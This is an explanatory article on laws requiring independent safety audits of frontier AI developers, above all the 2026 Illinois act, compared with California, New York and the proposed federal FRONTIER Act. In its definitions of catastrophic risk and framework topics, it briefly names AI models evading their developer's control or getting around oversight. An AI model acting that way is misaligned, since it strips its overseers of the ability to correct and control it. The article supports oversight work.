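# Mandatory third-party safety audits of large AI developers: what the laws require and the arguments for and against them

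## What a safety audit is and why lawmakers want one

In a safety audit of an AI developer, an outsider examines how the company handles the dangers of its models, compares the findings with a written standard, and reports to people who could not have examined the company themselves. The audit is mandatory when a law requires the developer to commission it. Supporters usually explain the idea by comparing it to a financial audit. In its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition, an American group that campaigns for AI legislation, likens the auditor to the accounting firm that signs off on a large corporation's books and stakes its reputation on the signature.

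The comparison with financial audits is imperfect because accountants have had generations to agree on what correct accounts look like. There is little agreement on which AI risks matter most or how they would arise, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy organization. It is also still hard to build a test that reliably measures what the tester wants to know.

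### Frontier models and the documents about them

The audit laws and bills concern frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. American states define these models by the computing power used to train them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26. The count includes the original training run and any later training that modifies the model.

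*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power does. That threshold rises as the best models improve. The statutory threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so more models will cross it as training runs grow, but a developer can calculate whether a model does. Illinois narrows the group further by revenue, placing the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

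These laws address a fairly narrow set of severe dangers. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

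Developers describe how they handle such risks in two sorts of document. A safety framework is the company's own rulebook. Companies began writing them before any state required it: by May 2025 twelve had published one, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by the count in Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. At the core of a framework is a sequence of steps. The developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them, adds protections if it has, and reviews both the tests and the protections before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The Illinois act lists ten topics in all. Besides those steps, a framework has to cover:

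- how the developer draws on national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the use of outside assessors;
- when and how the developer revises the framework;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- the response to safety incidents;
- the internal governance that puts the rules into effect;
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models, including a model getting around oversight.

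The law specifies the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide most of the details, such as where to set a threshold.

A transparency report covers one model, and the developer publishes it no later than the model's release. Much of it is product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. The developer may include all this in a longer document, usually called a system card or model card.

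A reader of these documents has very little to check them against. If a summary states that a new model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons, a reader who wanted to check that claim would want to know the test questions, the model's answers, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous knowledge, and who accepted the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that public material is rarely detailed enough to show the conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer, so they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. Homewood and colleagues add that within the company, the people who apply the framework know whether they follow it, but the board, senior managers and most other employees may not.

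### Three parties and four parts

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for this kind of work. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), from the board that writes international auditing standards (the IAASB), covers any engagement in which a practitioner gives a conclusion "designed to enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users". Accountants call this confidence "assurance".

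An audit involves three parties. The responsible party answers for whatever is being examined, and in an AI safety audit that is the developer. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are the state officials, customers, insurers and members of the public who will rely on the result. *The five elements*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. Advice that a company buys for its own benefit is consulting, and under the IAASB framework a consultant's report should avoid the word "audit".

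An audit consists of criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a report. The criteria are the standards that the auditor uses to judge the evidence. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model in the way it promised in its framework, but not whether the model is "safe" in the abstract, because two competent auditors would measure different things. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and notes that a law may supply them.

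Evidence is what the auditor gathers to judge whether the company meets the criteria, such as test records, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or interviews with staff. An auditor should not accept the job without access to enough evidence. If the scope of the work is badly restricted, the IAASB doubts that the engagement has a rational purpose. This concern is relevant to AI audits because the industry is so secretive.

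The auditor's conclusion can give reasonable assurance or a weaker form called limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state that the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a larger chance of being wrong and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the company had failed to comply. With financial statements, accountants call only the stronger kind an "audit" and call the weaker kind a "review". Neither kind guarantees compliance, and Brundage and colleagues warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more modest job that auditors take on.

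The auditor states the conclusion in a written report so that the intended users can see what the auditor examined and how much they can rely on the result.

### What an audit is not

Writers on AI policy use "audit" loosely. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) groups various outside checks under "third-party AI assessment", several of which are easy to confuse with an audit.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might find that a model correctly answers most of a set of difficult virology questions. An auditor would check whether the company ran the evaluation it had promised, reported the score honestly and did what its framework required at that score. An evaluation can therefore be evidence in an audit, but it doesn't show who in the company may overrule the safety team or whether the company has secured the model weights.

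Government inspectors work for the state and can use its powers directly, whereas an auditor is normally a private organization that reports its findings and leaves enforcement to others. Governments already test frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both found safety problems that developers addressed before release. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, mainly because most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the industry.

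Certification ends with a certificate that the company or product meets a standard. Anthropic, for example, holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. An audit may or may not lead to a certificate. The Illinois auditor must write a report that describes any material deviations and recommends improvements, which is much more informative than a certificate alone.

A company's own employees carry out its internal audits. They may know the business better than any outside auditor could, and the board may find their reports very useful, but people outside the company have less reason to believe those reports. Under the IAASB framework, an internal auditor who reports by these standards must prominently disclose the lack of independence and may not use the word "independent" in the report's title.

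### Following a rule and having a good rule

Suppose a company's safety framework requires staff to test every new model for knowledge useful in making weapons. Staff do test every model, keep careful records, and find each time that the model falls below the threshold. But the test consists of textbook questions, which don't cover many kinds of practical help that a model could give a would-be attacker.

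This company would pass a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, but not an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough for the risk. Homewood and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Evidence that a company kept its promises doesn't establish that the promises were sufficient, which takes far more technical judgment to determine. People disagree about which kind of review a law should require.

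### Why publication cannot settle the matter

Lawmakers have not required developers to publish everything outsiders would need to check their claims, and with good reason. A detailed analysis of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon would help a person trying to build one, and developers already withhold material of this kind. A full account of how a safeguard works helps people get around it. Details of a company's security could help a thief steal the model weights, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of developers than exists today, accept that many of these details are "legitimately confidential".

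The Illinois act lets a developer redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban is hard to enforce when the evidence of a falsehood is redacted, and the public cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary.

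A voluntary assessment in the fall of 2026 illustrates how much evidence a developer can remove from a public report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models, extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic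 wanted to withhold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still gave the public a second opinion from people who had seen evidence that the public cannot see. The reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's report. They agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

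An audit lets a developer share its secrets with one outsider, whose conclusion everyone else relies on. Because they rely on it, the auditor should not work for the developer. Companies decide when a model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. An audit shifts the need for trust from the developer to the auditor, who has to be competent, independent and able to keep information confidential. Confidentiality takes more effort than it might seem. METR (2026) has described a routine with six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename for each unreleased model. Its guidance even warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, since a denial also reveals information.

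Illinois is the only American state that requires such an audit. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois was the first to add a mandatory annual audit, which starts in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI developers.

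## The Illinois law of 2026, clause by clause

The Illinois legislature rewrote and passed the act in less than three weeks. Senate Bill 315 had been in the Illinois Senate since January 2025, but on May 11, 2026, its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment that replaced the whole text. She filed a second full rewrite on May 19, and the Senate passed the bill two days later by 52 votes to 5. All five opponents were Republicans, Dougherty reported. The House passed it on May 27 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it into law on July 6 as Public Act 104-0538.

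From January 1, 2027, the act requires developers to publish transparency reports, report serious incidents and respect the rights of whistleblowers. From January 1, 2028, they must also have a safety framework and commission an audit. Some summaries, including one by the law firm Cooley, give only the later date. Because of the gap between the dates, a large developer that releases a model in 2027 must summarize the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California's SB 53 already requires frameworks and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

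Large developers must also register in 2027 with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and each registered company pays a share of the agency's costs. The agency must publish a list of registered companies, so a year before the first audits the public will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers.

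### Who falls under the act

The act covers people and private organizations that train or start to train a frontier model, so it excludes government laboratories. Only large frontier developers must undergo an audit.

The $500 million in revenue that makes a developer large can come from any business, anywhere in the world. An AI laboratory owned by a retail chain with $20 billion in sales is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, even if the laboratory earns nothing. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold only $200 million of services is not a large developer, because investment isn't revenue. The start-up must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

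The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company does not owe an audit as soon as it grows large. Suppose a company that already has a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and the audit duty starts 90 days later, on about April 1. The 90-day delay applies only to the audit. The company needs a published safety framework on January 1, so it would be wise to write one while its revenue is still climbing.

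The act is less clear than an earlier draft about who counts as the developer of an altered model. The May 19 rewrite said that a company that originally trained a model was not the developer of a version that an unrelated company made from it, and that the unrelated company was a frontier developer only if it met the definition itself. The fourth *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 21, deleted both provisions. If a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^24 adapting it, the adapted model is above the threshold, because the count includes the original training run. But the company supplied only about half a percent of the computing, so it is debatable whether it "trains" a frontier model in the sense of the act.

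The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A developer may legally leave these out of its safety framework, and an auditor would have no grounds to object.

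### Holding developers to their own frameworks

Under Section 10(a), a large developer must write and publish a safety framework that covers the act's ten topics, from capability thresholds to the risks of internal use. The developer must then implement the framework and comply with it.

The act sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. On the use of outside assessors, one developer might promise to have outsiders test every model before release, while another might promise a single outside review each year. Both would have addressed the subject, and the auditor would hold each company to its own promise. A more demanding framework creates more ways to fail the audit, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to prefer vague wording.

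The review before release is the topic that comes closest to the question of whether a model is safe enough. If the framework requires a committee to review the protections before each release, an auditor can check that the committee met, saw the test results and made a decision. Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge whether the decision was right. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that outside judgments on a model's readiness for release would be the next step.

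A developer can also change the promises in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. During that time, the published framework may differ from the one in force, so an auditor needs to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

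### Hiring the auditor

Section 10(d) requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The developer finds the auditor, negotiates the contract and pays the fee.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test through specialists it has worked with, and the person who signs the report need not be one of them. But since the clause refers to experience, a firm that has never worked with such people probably can't qualify by promising to hire some. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from accounting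 that the act doesn't define.

Two rules protect the auditor's independence. First, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, which excludes an audit firm that owns shares in the developer or one in which the developer has invested. Second, the developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results, so a bonus for a clean report would be illegal. The act allows the prospect of being hired again next year, because that is not a condition on payment. The ban on financial interests applies to the two organizations. For individual members of the audit team, the act requires only that the report disclose any conflicts of interest.

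### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. This is much more than the public gets. For example, if the developer states in a transparency report that a model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the tests behind that statement.

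The clause refers only to "materials". It does not expressly give auditors the right to interview employees or run tests on a model, though an auditor could argue that a proper assessment of internal controls requires interviews. A sensible auditor would settle these points in the contract.

The developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, public safety, and national security. Among other measures, the act lets the developer restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of documents, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality requirements. Such restrictions are easy to defend for model weights or details of a possible biological attack, but an auditor who could take no notes at all would have trouble showing later how they reached their conclusion. The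 act limits the severity of these protocols only through their required purpose and the auditor's right of access.

### The seven parts of the report

The audit report must contain seven things. The first is a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. Second, if there were material deviations, the report must describe them, give the explanation and rationale for each, and include any recommendations for improving compliance. The third is a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out the rules.

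The remaining parts let a reader judge the audit itself. They list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts, the methodology, and the nature of the information reviewed. They also include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material", which leaves much to the auditor's judgment. Suppose a framework requires five tests before each release, and the developer did not run one of them on one of its five models. One auditor might regard this as a slip that the report need not mention, while another might consider it material, especially if the test concerned biological weapons. The first public reports will probably do much to shape how the two words are applied.

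The assessment of internal controls may be the most informative part of the audit. It covers whether the company has procedures that keep it following its rules, as well as whether it followed them this year. A company might have run every required test only because one conscientious employee kept reminding colleagues, with no procedure in place if she left. An auditor could find that this company complied and still describe its controls as weak.

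### Where the audit stops

Law firms' summaries of the act differ on what the auditor checks. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of "the Act's requirements". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers similarly to "the Act's obligations", and Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole law. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes a narrower audit that covers only the framework requirements.

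The enacted text falls between these readings. It calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The audit therefore covers the rules on transparency reports, redactions and false statements as well as those on safety frameworks. It also covers the requirement that developers send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any risk assessment on internal use of their models.

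The auditor does not have to check several other duties, which are in separate sections. Section 15 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Section 18 covers registration. Section 20 forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

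The boundary is not entirely sharp for incidents. A safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the developer must follow that description. An auditor would therefore examine whether the company has a working procedure for identifying incidents. If the developer also promises in its framework to notify the state within 72 hours, the auditor should check that too. If it makes no such promise, a late report to the state would violate Section 15 without being a deviation from Section 10. A developer can therefore decide, through the wording of its framework, whether the audit covers its legal deadlines.

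### Who gets to read it

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it on its website with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds as its public documents. Edly-Allen's first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, would have let officials see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold. Because of the change, the Attorney General may have to rely on a report that a company has redacted when deciding whether to sue that company.

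The developer can't lawfully remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing, and an improperly redacted report would arguably not be the "compliant document" the act requires. The auditor has seen the full text and could tell whether a redaction was necessary, but the act gives the auditor no role in choosing the redactions or writing the summary.

Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from Illinois's freedom of information law. Lawmakers evidently foresaw that officials might obtain such a report, although Section 10 gives them no right to it. A developer might hand it over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might seek it during a lawsuit.

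The full report should still exist by then, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Wilson Sonsini takes this to mean the relevant model, which would allow a company that withdrew the model in 2030 to destroy the report in 2035. But the literal wording could cover any of the company's frontier models, and a company that always had one deployed would then have to keep every report indefinitely.

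### Deadlines and missing duties

The act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year and sets a deadline that runs from the day the developer receives the report, but it does not limit the time between hiring and receipt. A developer could sign a contract in December 2028 and receive the report in September 2029. The public would then read it in October, perhaps after the company had released several newer models. The Attorney General could sue a company that never had the audit performed, but it is unclear how late an audit must be to count as not performed. The act also does not define the period that each audit covers. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost nothing to examine, because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty.

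Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A developer may use the same firm and the same lead auditor indefinitely. The act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who does careless work faces none, although the developer might sue for breach of contract.

The law also doesn't expressly require the developer to fix what the auditor finds. The auditor's recommendations aren't binding, and the developer doesn't have to publish a reply. The pressure to act on them is indirect. If the auditor found that the company was breaking its own framework, the company would still be breaking the law until it changed either its conduct or the framework, and the next auditor could report the same failure. But the company could leave a weakness in its internal controls unrepaired for years without breaking the law, unless its framework promised something better.

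Most of the detail in the audit clause comes from the May 19 rewrite, the second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The table compares the enacted clauses with those filed on May 11.

| Subject | Draft of May 11 | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including work with frontier safety experts |
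| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interest in either direction and no results-based pay |
| Security restrictions | None mentioned | Developer may restrict notes, copies and place of review |
| Breaches in the report | Any that the auditor identified | Material deviations |
| Time to publish | No deadline | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Report seen by officials on request | Redacted only as federal law required | Redacted on the same grounds as the public version |
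| Federal rules as a substitute | For incident reporting only | For the whole act, if they require equivalent audits |

The rewrite made the auditor more credible, because the first draft would have let a developer hire a firm it partly owned. It also gave developers another year, and more control over what the auditor could take away and what the state could read.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General may sue for the act's main penalties. A court may impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to have the audit performed, to publish or send a required document, or to report a critical safety incident. Making a materially false or misleading statement about risk or compliance is also a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. After a hearing, the emergency agency can separately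 charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration or one containing false information.

A developer also violates the act if it fails to comply with its own safety framework, for example by releasing a model without running a test it had promised to run. The Attorney General need not show that anyone was hurt or that the model was dangerous. The act therefore lets the state enforce documents that began as voluntary commitments, even though each company writes its own.

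The penalties are small for the companies most likely to pay them. A $3 million penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion, and 0.6% for one just over the threshold, at $500 million. The fine alone would give a large developer little reason to delay a valuable model for another round of tests. Several violations could add up to more, but the act has no rule for counting them, so it is unclear whether skipping one test on ten models would be one violation or ten.

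These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The law also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its section on penalties sets no fine for failing to report.

Private citizens cannot sue under the act. They may still be able to use an audit report in a lawsuit under another law, because the act leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place. Cooley warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and litigation, and that a report could show regulators where a company is weak. That risk may give a company that fears a large damages claim a stronger reason to follow its framework than the act's penalty does. It also gives the company a reason to redact heavily. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which would let them find and fix problems without having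 to publish the report.

### When federal rules can take the place of the act

Section 17 lets developers comply with the Illinois act by following federal rules instead. The emergency agency must designate the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. Their requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois. They must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and must require independent third-party audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit condition as an addition to the model set by California and New York.

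To use this route, a developer declares its intention to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates the Illinois act, and the Attorney General can sue over it.

Under the audit condition, federal rules qualify only if they require audits of the developer's risk assessments and of its "critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's own audit covers Section 10, which does not include the duty to report incidents to the state. Read literally, the condition would require a federal audit to examine something that the Illinois auditor may skip, so a federal law that copied the Illinois audit word for word might not qualify. The agency could read the condition less strictly, since the clause requires substantial equivalence.

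A voluntary federal program would not satisfy the condition. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A developer that took part in every review would still need the annual audit that Illinois requires.

### Challenges since the signing

The Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI developers. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that an executive order had directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The White House had given no sign by then of taking any state to court over such a law. After the Illinois act became law, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the California and New York laws had not faced a federal challenge, but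 thought the Illinois act might be more exposed because it requires an annual audit. No lawsuit over the act appears to have made the news by early December 2026.

Congress could do more to the audit requirement than the task force could, and it would not be bound by the conditions Illinois set in Section 17. If Congress passed a law that expressly overrode state rules on frontier models, the Illinois audit would end, whether or not the federal law required audits of its own. In September, Attorney General Kwame Raoul, the only official who can sue for the act's main penalties, joined 25 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate AI while preserving the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). In November, with a new Democratic Congress about to take office, Pritzker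 proposed a national agenda that included a federal framework covering AI safety, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

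## Other American bills and the voluntary federal accord

Before Illinois considered an annual audit, legislators in California and New York had put similar clauses into bills, but none of those clauses became law.

### Three earlier attempts

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closest to mandating audits. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's main section on developers' duties, following binding audit rules from a state agency.

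One of those duties was to take reasonable care that a model did not cause or enable a disaster such as mass casualties. An auditor checking compliance with this duty would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois act does not require. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. But they applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that never hired an auditor would mainly have risked a court order.

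The state Senate approved an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objections were to the bill's whole approach, and the veto blocked the audit requirement along with the other provisions.

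After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener drew on their report when he expanded his next bill, SB 53, in July 2025. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, quotes the report's motto, "trust, but verify". The July version required annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2030.

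The audit clause was gone by the time the Assembly amended the bill on September 5. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of those amendments, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. Lobbying could plausibly explain the loss of the audit clause, but Winshell was describing the law in general.

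New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version introduced in early 2025 would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill that June. Amended bills don't give reasons for cuts, so the reason for this one is harder to establish than for SB 1047.

California and New York both ended up relying on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to state in their transparency reports whether third-party evaluators were involved, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A company that used none can comply by saying so. New York settled for published frameworks and incident reports.

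California returned to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, though a system for recognizing auditors could make a later mandate easier to run. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the registry bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute.

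Another Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would have limited the liability of developers that published safety rules. The act that Illinois adopted does not offer this protection.

### Two sizes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for outside checks is a federal bill, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. It then sorts developers by revenue and by how much they spend on AI, counting affiliated companies and looking back over three years:

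- a large frontier developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Counting spending changes which companies are covered. The start-up imagined earlier, which raised $5 billion but sold only $200 million of services, would not need an audit in Illinois. Under the federal bill, it would need one once it had spent $1 billion of that money on AI. A retail group with $20 billion in sales that trained a frontier model for $300 million would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

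Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit. Most of the audit clause matches the Illinois act almost word for word, including the competence test, the ban on financial interests and the seven parts of the report. As in Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no license.

The federal audit would be narrower, checking compliance only with the developer's safety framework and not with the rules on transparency reports or false statements. But the auditor could see "materials, records, personnel, systems", so there would be no argument about whether the law allows interviews. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework, while Illinois leaves its content largely to the company.

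The bill is unclear about how much of this report the government may see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together, the clauses probably give the Under Secretary everything and the Attorney General less, which is odd because the Attorney General would be the one to sue.

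### The licensed reviewers

Each very large developer would have to undergo the compliance audit and also retain a licensed IVO for "ongoing assessment" of whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. This assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

The bill does define adequate mitigation. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Read literally, a developer can pass this test without doing what it reasonably could to reduce the risk. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is $50 million, so the model would pass easily if it brought its users several billion dollars in benefits, even if a $1 million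 safeguard could have removed most of the danger. Estimates of such rare events are also very uncertain, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten or more.

To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and which staff and subcontractors would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation at the developers it assesses. No auditor can ensure that, so an official who read "ensure" literally might license nobody. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

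An IVO would lose its license if:

- its plan turned out to be materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it failed to meet its obligations under the act;
- models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation.

As an exception to the last ground, the IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer had not carried out. An IVO therefore has a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It may also have a reason to record too many as a precaution, which would make it hard for officials to pick out the serious warnings.

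The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see the final version first and negotiate the wording. If a report arrived on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to tell the IVO what it intended to do. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that was enough. By March 31 the developer would have to send the government its own account, with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

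Officials could see the unredacted report on request and review redactions that looked too broad. They could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days of that finding. An annual audit has no equivalent, which matters because a company may release several models between audits.

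### What follows a bad finding

A developer that failed to retain an IVO, denied it access or missed a reporting deadline would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A year without an IVO could cost up to $365 million. The same daily rate would apply to large developers that breached their other duties, including the duty to follow their own safety frameworks. The Illinois maximum is $3 million for each violation after the first.

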